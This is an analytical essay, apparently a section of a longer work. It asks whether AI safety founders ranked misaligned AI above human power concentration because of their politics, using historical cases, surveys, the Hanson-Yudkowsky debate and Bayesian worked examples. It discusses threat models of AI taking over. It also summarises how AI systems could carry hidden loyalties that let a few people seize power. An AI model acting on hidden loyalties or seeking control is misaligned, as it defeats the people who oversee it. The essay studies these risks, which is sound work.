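For most of the essay, Russell is the example a critic would hope to find, a man of the left whose concern about new technology was the rulers who would use it. But he concluded that the only solid hope was for one group, perhaps the United States, to dominate the world and gradually turn its empire into an orderly world government, though he added that the collapse of civilisation might be preferable. He feared war even more than tyranny, so he was prepared to accept a tyranny that would end war.

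Haldane and Russell were both on the left, wrote at the same time and discussed much the same inventions, yet only Russell made the abuse of power his main subject. Socialism can't explain this difference, but transhumanism might. Bell and Taillandier find that transhumanists of every political kind have tended to put changing human nature ahead of designing better institutions. They also find that both socialist and liberal transhumanists wanted a scientific or economic elite to lead everyone else. If so, the critics may be blaming libertarianism for an effect of transhumanism. People who expect technology to remake humanity may neglect institutions regardless of how large a role they want the state to have.

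Three writers are too few to establish this. They also weren't comparing the two dangers people now disagree about, since Haldane mentioned rogue machines only briefly and Russell didn't mention them at all.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing and I. J. Good both raised the possibility of losing control of machines before extropianism existed. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good, his former wartime colleague, wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

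They show that someone who isn't an extropian can worry about machines taking control, but not that such a person would rank this above the danger of people using machines to take control, because neither writer compared the two dangers. Turing's remark takes up a few lines at the end of a talk about whether machines can think. Their technical writing also reveals little about their politics, so they are poor test cases for political influence.

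Haldane, Turing and Good were connected, so a historian can't count them as three thinkers who noticed the danger independently. Turing and Good worked together at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and talked about intelligent machines there. Haldane and Turing had both read the novelist Samuel Butler, who wondered after reading Darwin's *Origin of Species* whether machines might evolve too. Butler had worried Haldane, and Turing's lecture cites him.

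This line of influence extends to the founders. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good in a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, and extropians read Vinge eagerly. Part of the founders' fear may therefore have come from Butler, Turing and Good, none of whom got it from libertarian politics. Politics might still have affected which older warnings the founders took up.

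Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in machines, is a much better test, because his politics were clearly unlike the extropians' and he did compare the dangers. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he attacked the belief that free competition regulates itself. In 1947 he published his refusal to send one of his wartime papers to a man working on guided missiles, and in 1949 he wrote to the leader of the American car workers' union to warn him about automated factories.

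In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener considered a French reviewer's suggestion that machines might one day govern whole countries. He wrote that the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use such a machine to control everyone else. He explicitly ranked this concentration of power above the danger of the machine seizing control for itself, because he thought machines were far too crude to do that.

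By 1960 Wiener had changed his emphasis. A computer program had learned to beat its programmer at draughts, and he warned in *Science* that machines could act too quickly for people to correct them. He said we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Many AI safety researchers regard this article as an early statement of the alignment problem.

Wiener's politics hadn't moved towards the free market in those ten years, but machines had improved. The control argument predicts this pattern. Wiener's case is therefore quite good evidence that beliefs about AI can by themselves change someone's threat model.

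Wiener also gives the critic some support. He kept writing about power, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he was still complaining about people who hand decisions to machines to avoid being held responsible. This is roughly what the critics' explanation predicts of a pessimist about control who didn't trust markets. But Wiener was much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and someone who thinks control is merely difficult has a good reason to keep both dangers in mind. To separate the explanations properly, a historian would need someone who shared Wiener's politics and Yudkowsky's pessimism but had never heard of either man.

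### Researchers in China

China looks like a promising place to find such a person. Its researchers work under a Communist government, whose politics are very far from extropianism, and many of them worry about AI escaping human control. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. It lists loss of control alongside misuse, accidents and risks to society as a whole. That month Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists in a statement from Shanghai on keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control.

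These documents show that concern about misalignment can survive in a very different political system, but they are weak evidence about where the concern originated. Hinton works in Canada, and the Shanghai statement came from a series of meetings that Chinese and Western scientists had organised together. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has been available in Chinese since 2015. Some Chinese researchers may have developed the concern independently, but showing this would require a study of their earlier writings.

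A list of risks also doesn't show which ones a person considers worse, and almost any cautious engineer would include both loss of control and misuse.

Even a clear ranking would be hard to interpret, because Chinese researchers can't say everything they think about power. An employee of a state-backed laboratory would be unwise to publish a paper on how the leadership could use AI to make its rule permanent. Researchers can discuss the same danger when foreigners are responsible for it. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. If Chinese safety researchers write little about a domestic coup, an outsider can't tell whether they consider it a low priority or are being cautious.

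American researchers have a milder version of this problem. Someone at a company that hopes to build superintelligence can criticise misaligned AI more comfortably than they can criticise an ambitious chief executive. A critic who treats silence as evidence should first consider what the person would have risked by speaking.

### The field's later members

Defenders often point out that most people in AI safety today aren't libertarians, which is true as far as anyone has measured. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for the company AE Studio. About 55% described themselves as progressive to some extent and only four people as conservative, while others wrote in their own political labels. Respondents valued compassion highly and tradition little, but their scores for liberty were roughly normally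 distributed around the middle of the scale. If libertarian values still drove the movement, more people would probably score near the top.

The Effective Altruism Survey covers a wider movement and had similar results. The 72% figure for members on the left or centre left came from one edition, and the 2022 edition again found a large majority in that group. The field has changed quickly since these surveys, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to its members' politics at the end of 2026.

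The AE Studio sample wasn't random either. Berg and colleagues found nearly all of their respondents by posting on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started, and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible response. Researchers who dislike the forum would have been less likely to see the post. Still, the sample included more than forum enthusiasts. Some respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several universities, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

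A better sample would still provide little evidence about why the founders put misalignment first, because the communities in it may not be independent cases. Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Tylor thought that customs which kept appearing together must be connected. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had copied their customs from a common source, in which case they might be "duplicate copies of the same original". Galton's problem, as it is now called, is that a hundred societies that inherited a custom from one ancestor don't provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence about what causes it.

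Most alignment researchers are copies in this sense, because they learned which problems were important from reading lists, advisers and colleagues that trace back to the founders. Only about 40% of those in the AE Studio survey had been involved for two years or more, so most arrived long after others had set the agenda. Their progressive politics can't have affected a decision Yudkowsky made when many of them were small children.

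Statisticians can estimate how much information such a group provides from its size, *n*, and the correlation between any two members' opinions, *r*. The group's average is about as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For 125 researchers, that is about nine people if the correlation is 0.1 and two if it is 0.5. These correlations are invented, but they show how much shared sources can reduce the information a large group provides.

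Selection makes the problem worse. Two progressive computer science students might both read *Superintelligence*. One finds it convincing and becomes an alignment researcher. The other thinks the author ignored corporate power and goes to work for a group such as AlgorithmWatch. A survey of alignment researchers will include only the first student, and a defender may then report that progressives agree with the founders.

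The field's apparent agreement may mislead even its own members. Berg and colleagues asked respondents what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought the community did. They also greatly overestimated how much their colleagues valued intelligence compared with hard work and the ability to cooperate, though they accurately predicted one another's views on technical approaches. A newcomer who adopts a priority because everyone else seems to hold it could therefore be deferring to a consensus that is partly imaginary.

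Later members provide good evidence about what sustains the priority. A field full of progressives still puts misalignment first, so the priority doesn't depend on its supporters being libertarians. This refutes the claim that alignment researchers still hold the founders' politics, but not the claim that they inherited the founders' conclusions without the politics.

### What the comparisons are worth

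No community passes every part of the test. Wiener comes nearest, and he moved from one ranking towards the other as machines improved.

| Community | Politics | Main fear | Independence from the founders | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Bernal | Socialist, though Bernal's Marxism was still developing | War and human irrationality more than rulers or machines | They wrote first, but later transhumanists read them | Moderate, and suggests that transhumanism matters more than libertarianism |
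| Russell | Left-wing, with some sympathy for anarchism | Rulers using science to tighten their control, and war | He wrote first | Low, because he didn't consider rogue machines |
| Turing and Good | Unclear from their work on machines | Machines taking control | They wrote first, but influenced each other and probably the founders | Low, because neither ranked the dangers |
| Wiener | Left-leaning and hostile to faith in markets | Rulers using machines in 1950, and increasingly the machines themselves by 1960 | He wrote first | The highest here, and mostly favours the control argument |
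| Chinese researchers | Varied, under a Communist government | Loss of control, among other risks | Partial at best | Low, and almost none on domestic power |
| Later alignment researchers | Mostly progressive in 2024 | Misalignment | Very little | Almost none on the origin of the priority, but good on what sustains it |

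## Testing against disagreement among the founders

The founders argued with one another in public for years, so we can use their disagreements to separate causes that usually occur together. If two founders had the same politics but feared different things, something else must explain the difference. If founders with different politics shared a fear, it didn't depend on the politics of either. Politics could still be one influence among several in both cases. Similarly, two sisters can share a gene that makes people taller but differ in height because one was ill as a child.

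The best example of the first pattern is Yudkowsky's long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. The best example of the second is Bostrom, who came to share Yudkowsky's fear after giving up the extropians' politics.

### Two critics of government

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. According to LessWrong's guide to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated again in person in June 2011, and Yudkowsky's institute published the posts as a book in 2013.

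Yudkowsky described his politics in *True Rejection* (2011), an essay for Cato Unbound, a libertarian think tank's web magazine. He called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a minarchist, someone who wants the state to do very little. He said his libertarianism rested mainly on a factual belief that, about 90% of the time, a bright idea for a government policy is botched or has side effects nobody considered. The essay fills part of the gap in the record of his politics between 2005 and 2022.

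That helps the critics, because someone who believes it won't expect a law to stop a man like Dr Reeves. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he wanted to "run screaming into the night" at the thought of the government using advanced technology to reconfigure people's brains, so he could imagine officials misusing a powerful invention.

He offered a political explanation of his own. The Soviet Union taught that the right schoolbooks could make people unselfish, and he guessed that the commitment to communism came first and the belief about human nature followed because it was politically convenient. He admitted that he hadn't studied the history. His critics explain his views in the same way, so his admirers can't easily object to this kind of explanation in itself.

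Hanson's politics are harder to classify. On his homepage he writes, "My core politics is 'I don't know'", and adds that he likes to explore ways of decentralising government. In another version of the page, he wants to explore this for most functions of government "as far as possible". He also invented "futarchy", a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Both men therefore distrusted government, but they did not share a political label.

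### What they disagreed about

According to the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), Hanson expected people to copy human brains into software, which would flood the labour market with cheap digital workers. Yudkowsky took more seriously the possibility that an AI would improve itself within weeks or hours until it could take over the world. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson thought the change would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

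Hanson argued mostly from economic history. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 2008) argued that people overrate self-sufficiency, because wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. An AI that outgrew the whole economy alone would be an extreme exception. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could double its abilities in about an hour, before any rival team could react. He also doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could describe very different AI systems, and asked whether builders could slow an AI down as it approached human level and find out what its goals were.

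Yudkowsky replied that brains and economies are poor guides to what software can do. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He compared such an AI to a pile of uranium, in which someone can start a runaway reaction just by adding more uranium. An AI that was improving itself slowly might likewise begin to improve rapidly if it gained access to many more computers.

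None of these premises is obviously political. Hanson also conceded that if Yudkowsky was right about the speed, and nobody could stop other people from building AI, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with a friendly one. He said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition on those assumptions. By his own account, then, it was his beliefs about AI that kept him from sharing Yudkowsky's priority, as we would expect if the control argument is right.

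The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson in a reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016). Caplan agreed that a hostile AI might hide its intentions until it was nearly sure of winning, but disagreed "at least in spirit" that AI might gain abilities very rapidly. His agreement with Hanson isn't independent evidence, since they are colleagues at George Mason University, but he is another libertarian who didn't find rogue AI especially alarming.

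Politics may still have influenced what each man found plausible. A reader who commented on *Singletons Rule OK*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, suggested that economists associate competition with good results because the competitors they study are human, with families and reputations to consider. Using this to dismiss Hanson would be Bulverism, but as a guess about causes, it is no worse than the critics' guess about Yudkowsky. It also suggests that profession may have mattered more than politics, since Hanson, an economist, expected an economy of digital workers, while Yudkowsky, who had spent years trying to design a mind, expected a single powerful one.

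### An argument about who would rule

Much of the debate was about power. In the post "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that if rival groups believed a technology would decide everything, they might treat the race for it as a total war, and the belief would become self-fulfilling. A group that suddenly completed the last step towards brain emulation could become enormously rich and might turn its lead into an overwhelming military advantage.

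He quoted Carl Shulman, another participant, who expected any American or Chinese president who understood the situation to nationalise a company with such a lead. Shulman added that if people could control emulations well enough to live off their work, they could use them to impose a single authority on the world. This is close to Reeves's plan, though Shulman made the point seventeen years before Forethought published its report. He saw a potential benefit as well as a danger, since he thought a state with loyal emulations could disarm the world's dictatorships.

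Hanson then applied his warning to Yudkowsky, telling him that building an AI and planning for it to take over the world sounded like "a declaration of total war". Yudkowsky objected that he had not yet stabbed anyone in the throat, and that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket.

Yudkowsky was defending Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a single decision-maker for the whole world. He thought a future without central authority would be abhorrent, because rivals would waste the universe's resources on fighting and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in private. A reader named Chris answered that any government with absolute power terrified him, and cited Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt. Yudkowsky replied that "Acton is for humans", and that a well-designed AI need not share our weakness for power. He conceded that trusting the people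 who set it up was "not simple", but said no more about it in that reply.

A critic can fairly say that Yudkowsky noticed the problem but did not pursue it. He did much the same in another comment, about incompetent projects that would tell an AI to impose "Libertarianism!" or "Social democracy!" He expected such projects to destroy the world. He added that he would oppose them even if the AI did what it was told, but he called that concern, which was about power concentration, "a separate issue".

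However, the people pressing Yudkowsky about power were an economist who wanted to decentralise government and a reader who feared government above all. In this debate, distrust of the state made people more worried about a tyrant. Yudkowsky distrusted the state too, so that distrust can't explain why he was less worried than they were.

He also said that if he was wrong, and minds couldn't improve themselves fast enough to take over, he would try to have uploaded people set up a central constitution, perhaps under majority control. Without a sudden takeover, then, he would have turned to designing institutions. That fits the control argument better than it fits a settled distrust of political remedies, though it is easy to say what one would do in a situation one doesn't expect.

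### More and Bostrom

Bell and Taillandier say transhumanists disagreed about the state. Max More drew on the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and criticised every formal political organisation, including libertarian parties. Some extropians wanted to keep a minimal state, but most wanted private companies to take over even the police and national defence. Max More expected Earth to remain "statist" and put his hopes in space.

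Bostrom was among the extropians who founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make room for other political views. He thought the state should subsidise beneficial human enhancements and ban harmful ones.

His case for limiting national sovereignty starts from the fact that people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which is impossible with extinction. Markets won't solve the problem either, because protecting humanity's long-term survival may earn nothing today. He concluded that states would have to cooperate to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. In 2002 he argued that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual moral objection to violating a country's sovereignty, a conclusion very different from More's.

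Bostrom fits the second pattern when paired with Yudkowsky rather than with More, who dismissed predictions of doom. By 2014 both Bostrom and Yudkowsky put misaligned AI at or near the top of their concerns, although Bostrom favoured global regulation and Yudkowsky had recently called himself a minarchist. Someone could evidently hold this priority without being a libertarian. But Bostrom had come from the extropians' circle and knew Yudkowsky's work, so he may have picked up the fear there and kept it when he gave up the politics.

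If the political explanation is right, Bostrom should have written more than Yudkowsky about the concentration of power, and he probably did. He warned early about repressive world regimes, and in 2020 he and two co-authors wrote that drastic technological change would probably benefit economic elites and powerful states. They said that anyone who disliked such shifts in wealth and power had a reason to want continuity. The critic can count this as modest support, although 2020 is after the founding period.

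Bostrom was also more comfortable with central power than a libertarian would be. *Superintelligence* discusses efficient surveillance and uniform international regulation as ways to make rival powers cooperate. A writer may write at length about power because he hopes to use it.

### Complaints from other transhumanists

Some transhumanists thought Bostrom's fear of rogue AI meant he had abandoned their principles. If transhumanism led naturally to that fear, they should have welcomed it.

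In 2015 the sociologist Steve Fuller called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded. Fuller complained that Bostrom was precautionary when he should have been "proactionary", More's word for a willingness to take risks for the sake of progress. Fuller's model was Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who looked for opportunities even in nuclear war. Fuller also objected that Bostrom drew too sharp a line between people and machines, when the two might merge.

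This disagreement counts against the simplest explanation from intellectual ancestry, in which transhumanism produces a fear of AI. An explanation based on what Bostrom noticed could survive it, because a person can reject his old friends' optimism and still overlook the same things they did, and Fuller did not criticize Bostrom for neglecting tyrants.

Ben Goertzel, the extropian who had complained about Microsoft in 1996, later became research director of Yudkowsky's institute. In 2010 he published the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The scary idea was roughly that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and then probably bring disaster. Goertzel accepted that advanced AI was risky, but he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument for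 this idea.

A critic can use this as evidence that the institute settled on its priority before anyone had written out a proper case for it. But the argument existed by 2008, although it was scattered across hundreds of blog posts. Hanson summarised it in four paragraphs that year, disputing its premises but accepting that the strategy followed from them.

Goertzel's later objection was more political. Bell and Taillandier report that in 2015 he criticised "AI vanguardism", a phrase they connect with Bostrom's hope that a highly centralised artificial authority could solve the world's coordination problems. Lenin thought a small party of revolutionaries should lead the workers, and Goertzel's phrase suggests a similar role for a small group with the best AI. This was another objection from within the extropian circle to a few people holding too much power.

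### Later dissent about priorities

More recent dissenters have tried to explain why the field neglects what it does, and their explanations are a useful check on those the critics give. The dissenters knew the field well and had good reason to mention the founders' politics if they thought it caused the neglect.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp came closest in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that research on existential risk relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism, longtermism and the view that more total happiness makes a world better. Few people hold all of these views, and Cremer and Kemp objected to such a small group deciding which risks mattered for everyone. They wanted more varied methods and more democratic judgement. Their explanation is ideological, but the ideology is mainly transhumanism and utilitarian ethics, with no special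 role for free markets.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that, whatever its members' motives, it tends to do things that increase its own power, such as raising large sums and seeking influence in governments. He attributed this to the community's concern with consequences, its sense of urgency and its focus on elites with similar motives. He attributed the focus on elites partly to "a founder effect", a term from biology for the way a population started by a few individuals keeps their traits. His recommendations included more work on preventing AI from concentrating power.

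Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, explained the neglect of politics differently. He said that the people who built the field between 2005 and 2013 needed to be good at abstract, unconventional thinking, and that the community still finds it easier to think about the distant future than about the next twenty years of politics. On this account, the founders' intellectual habits mattered more than their opinions about government.

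Ngo also described two political camps. People who see AI risk as a kind of anarchy, in which a few terrorists or companies could do enormous harm, want central control and tend to be Democrats. Those who see it as a concentration of power want decentralisation and tend to be Republicans or work in Silicon Valley. He leans towards the second camp. The critics would expect roughly the reverse, since the people who distrust government are the ones worried about concentrated power.

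A reader objected that the American left had complained for years about the power of technology companies, and Ngo agreed as far as corporate power was concerned. So political views may have more effect on which concentrations of power people notice than on whether they notice any. This supports the critics' narrower claim that the founders paid too little attention to private power.

*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to another of Ngo's posts, blames the field's failures on "political naivety" and on treating safety as a purely intellectual and scientific problem. Libertarianism can lead to an aversion to politics, but the two are different. Someone who thinks that policies fail 90% of the time has little reason to study them. A programmer who finds politics tedious will end up equally ignorant, and an outsider would struggle to tell these two people apart.

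*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways in which AI could help a few people seize power. Dr Reeves used two of them, replacing people with AI systems loyal to him and hiding that loyalty in systems that others adopted. The third is for a small group to have sole access to the AI that is best at strategy, weapons design or hacking. The paper recommends audits for hidden loyalties, clear rules against using AI for coups, and giving several groups access to the strongest systems. Its case rests on these mechanisms, so a reader can accept all of it and still think that libertarianism had nothing to do with the neglect.

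None of these dissenters treats libertarianism as the main cause. This is only weak evidence against the political explanation, because members of a community may not notice assumptions they share.

### Counting the founders

The table compares the political views and AI risk priorities of the five founders and early participants whose views on both are reasonably well documented. A person counts as a libertarian if by 2014 he had called himself one or had rejected the state in his own writing. He counts as putting misalignment first if he treated misaligned AI as the most serious danger, or one of the most serious, in his main writings on AI up to that year.

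| Person | Stated politics | Main fear | Libertarian? | Misalignment first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Small-"l" libertarian and minarchist | Misaligned AI | Yes | Yes |
| More | Rejected the state and trusted markets | Coercion and central control | Yes | No |
| Hanson | "I don't know", with an interest in decentralising government | Conflict between people racing for a decisive technology | No | No |
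| Bostrom | No party label, but favoured regulation and global coordination | Existential risks, especially misaligned AI by 2014 | No | Yes |
| Goertzel | No label, but complained that free markets drift into monopoly | None clearly stated, though he doubted the case for probable disaster | No | No |

One of the two libertarians put misalignment first, as did one of the other three founders. A critic could report that the libertarians were more likely to do so (50% versus 33%).

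But Hanson's place in the table is debatable. He wants to decentralise government as far as possible, which makes him a libertarian by many people's standards. In a later post, *My Politics*, he asked five language models which existing groups would be good allies for him. Their top two were rationalism and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster AI development, and the next three included anarcho-capitalism. If he counts as a libertarian, one of the three libertarians put misalignment first, compared with one of the other two founders. This reverses the percentages, so a defender could now report that libertarians were less likely to put misalignment first.

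Goertzel could also be reclassified as a libertarian. Bell and Taillandier present his 2015 criticism as libertarian, although in 1996 he argued against More's faith in markets. With both men reclassified, one in four libertarians put misalignment first, as did the only person left in the other group.

With only five people, even a perfect match between politics and priorities would prove little. If the only two libertarians had also been the only two to put misalignment first, chance alone would produce that match one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two people out of five. The debates are better evidence than the count because they show what reasons people gave and which premises they were willing to reconsider.

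### Dissent that leaves no record

The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied members of an organisation can either complain or leave. Someone who leaves early may never write down a disagreement for a historian to find.

A field can look more united than it was if dissenters leave at a higher rate than others. Suppose that 30 of 100 early researchers disagree with the field's priority because they think power concentration should come first. If 60% of the dissenters leave, but only 10% of the others do, 12 dissenters remain in a field of 75. In a survey, 16% would disagree with the field's priority, about half the original share, even though nobody had changed their mind.

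There is some evidence of pressure to leave or keep quiet. When *Democratising Risk* appeared, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures might make it impossible to get funding, though the two didn't know whether this fear was justified. According to Ngo, the community habitually favours people who worry about AI risk when it gives out jobs and grants. That is sensible when hiring for a cause, but it will also turn away people who would have worried about something else. Records of dissent would also omit anyone who never joined, such as a political scientist who read the institute's website in 2005, decided that its members had no interest in governments and went off to study elections.

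On the other hand, the community has sometimes taken great care to preserve criticism. Yudkowsky's institute published Hanson's side of their debate in a book of more than 700 pages. But Hanson had a university job and didn't depend on the institute for money. In 2010, a junior researcher who wanted to work on coups would have had more to lose by saying so.

The missing dissent could distort the test in either direction. If the people who left were mostly social democrats worried about corporate power, the surviving record lacks some of the best evidence for the political explanation. If they were mostly libertarians like Hanson, who doubted that AI would take off suddenly, the record lacks some of the best evidence against it. A historian could start with people who stopped posting to the extropians' list or SL4 between 2000 and 2005, and ask them why they left.

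## Calculating how far confidence should change

The tests against dates, other communities and the founders' disagreements gave the political explanation only modest support, but they didn't refute it. Someone who thinks it may be true still has to decide how far to lower their confidence that misalignment should come first. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can help, but whoever uses it has to choose the probabilities to put into it. The numbers in these examples are therefore illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

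### What the founders' word is worth

Suppose Colin believes that misalignment deserves priority over power concentration because the founders say so, and that he would have given this claim a 25% chance if he had never heard of them. How much their endorsement should change his confidence depends on how likely they were to endorse the claim if it was true and how likely if it was false. If those chances were 60% and 20%, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning it is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

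If there were 100 research fields like this one, each with its own founders, the claim would be true in 25 of them. The founders would endorse it in 15 of those 25, and also in 15 of the 75 fields where it is false. Colin knows only that his field's founders endorsed the claim. That happens in 30 fields, and the claim is true in half of them, so his confidence should rise from 25% to 50%.

Now suppose that, because of politics, the founders had a 60% chance of endorsing the claim whether or not it was true. They endorse it in 15 of the 25 fields where it is true and in 45 of the 75 where it is false. It is true in 15 of those 60 fields, or 25%, which is the confidence Colin started with. He has lost a reason to believe the claim without gaining a reason to disbelieve it.

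To push Colin's confidence below 25%, a critic would have to show that the founders' thinking was anti-reliable in Klement's sense, not just unreliable. For example, his confidence would fall to 10% if the founders had a 20% chance of reaching their conclusion when it was true and a 60% chance when it was false.

Colin probably isn't sure whether politics was the cause. If he gives it even odds, the chance that the founders would endorse a false claim is halfway between 20% and 60%, or 40%. They would then endorse the claim in 15 fields where it is true and 30 where it is false, so his confidence should be 15/45, or 33%.

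This is lower than 37.5%, the midpoint between 25% and 50%, because the endorsement is itself some evidence that politics was at work. Founders led by politics endorse the claim in 60 fields out of 100 and other founders in only 30, so Colin's even odds become two to one once he takes the endorsement into account. (If he had already taken it into account when he settled on even odds, 37.5% would be the right answer.)

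The same figures can also describe a case in which politics certainly influenced the founders, but only enough to raise their chance of endorsing a false claim from 20% to 40%. This is closer to the explanation a critic should defend, although given the results of the historical tests, even this may overstate the influence of politics.

### Adding other evidence

Unlike Colin, Ines has evidence of her own about AI, so her calculation has another step. It is easier to do with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, and Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

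odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ines's other evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6 and doesn't depend on the founders. If their endorsement has its full ratio of 3, her odds are 1/3 × 3 × 6, which is 6 to 1, or about 86%. If politics would have produced the endorsement either way, its ratio is 1 and her odds are 2 to 1, or about 67%. If there is an even chance that politics was the cause, the ratio is 1.5 and her odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

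So proof that politics caused the endorsement would lower Colin's confidence from 50% to 25%, but Ines's only from 86% to 67%. The proof divides the odds by three in both cases, but dividing high odds by three takes off fewer percentage points, and the effect continues to shrink as her other evidence improves. If that evidence had a ratio of 60, the same discovery would move her from about 98% to 95%, so a defender with evidence that strong could accept the critics' claim about the mailing lists and remain confident.

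The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so Galton's problem and White's warning about double counting both apply.

### A one-sided search

A critic should object to the figure of 6, because if politics influenced the founders' priority, it may also have influenced which arguments their successors developed and which evidence they looked for. The evidence Ines relies on would then have the same cause as the endorsement she has learned to discount.

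Every piece of evidence from a one-sided search can be sound. Suppose a detective with two suspects searches only the first man's house and finds muddy boots that fit the footprints at the scene. The boots are real evidence against him, but they would count for less if the second man had a similar pair, and the detective hasn't checked whether he does.

In the illustration, the ratio of 6 could come from a 60% chance of finding a case this good if misalignment deserves priority, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. But suppose clever people spent twenty years building the case about misaligned machines, while hardly anyone spent a year on the case about human tyrants. The case about machines might well be impressive even if tyrants were the bigger problem. If the chance of finding such a case when misalignment doesn't deserve priority was 30% instead of 10%, the ratio would fall from 6 to 2.

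| What produced the founders' endorsement | Endorsement alone | With other evidence at a ratio of 6 | With other evidence at a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their judgement of the dangers | 50% | 86% | 67% |
| Even odds between judgement and politics | 33% | 75% | 50% |
| Politics, whatever the truth | 25% | 67% | 40% |

Someone who began at 86% and accepted both of the critic's points would end at 40%, and would no longer think that misalignment probably deserves priority. That drop is much larger than the endorsement alone could cause. Their confidence would still be above 25%, because a one-sided search weakens the evidence it finds without turning it into evidence for the other side.

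Some signs suggest that the search has been one-sided. Few people work on power concentration, as the 80,000 Hours count showed. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its AI models. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three threat models the report introduced: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic worked out the misalignment model more formally than the other two. None of the three is specifically about people using AI to seize power, though the list isn't meant to be exhaustive.

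However, the search could have been one-sided because of commercial motives or the control argument rather than the founders' politics. The 67% at the top right of the table is for someone who thinks that the founders judged the dangers honestly but that the later search was still one-sided.

### Garfinkel on risks that are hard to analyse

Ben Garfinkel, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, argued in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022) that people who study existential risk worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord ranks nuclear war and climate change last among the leading dangers. Climate researchers can use tested models and records of past temperature changes, whereas researchers on misaligned AI had to rely on abstract arguments, rough analogies and the single example of human evolution.

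Garfinkel explained the pattern by imagining two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays, and otherwise it never pays. The player can't see the payouts, but the first machine has a model number, so he can call the manufacturer, and he will probably learn that it never pays. The second machine has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%, and he should then play that one. Similarly, several dangers may look equally alarming at first. Research will probably show that the ones people can study aren't serious, and the others will still look alarming.

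This is partly a defence of the community, since the player is behaving sensibly. It is also a rival to the political explanation, because it would make socialists and libertarians alike especially afraid of misaligned AI. It less clearly explains why misalignment ranked above power concentration, because historians can study many coups and dictatorships but none in which machines replaced the soldiers.

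The slot machines are a problem for Colin. The community would have kept worrying about misalignment even if its members had learned almost nothing about it, so he can't infer much from their worry. Ines has a problem too, because on a subject this hard, researchers can spend years collecting reasons for alarm that would all have looked the same had the danger been small. This is another reason to think a ratio of 6 may be too high.

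As Garfinkel pointed out, the starting point matters a great deal when the evidence is weak. Some people seem to start near 50% and want evidence before lowering their estimate, while he and others start low and want arguments before raising theirs. Suppose the founders' endorsement is worthless as evidence and the other evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who starts at 10% ends at 18%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 67%. The 49-point difference is about as large as the combined effect of the critic's two points. Two people can therefore agree completely about the founders' politics and still disagree about the priority.

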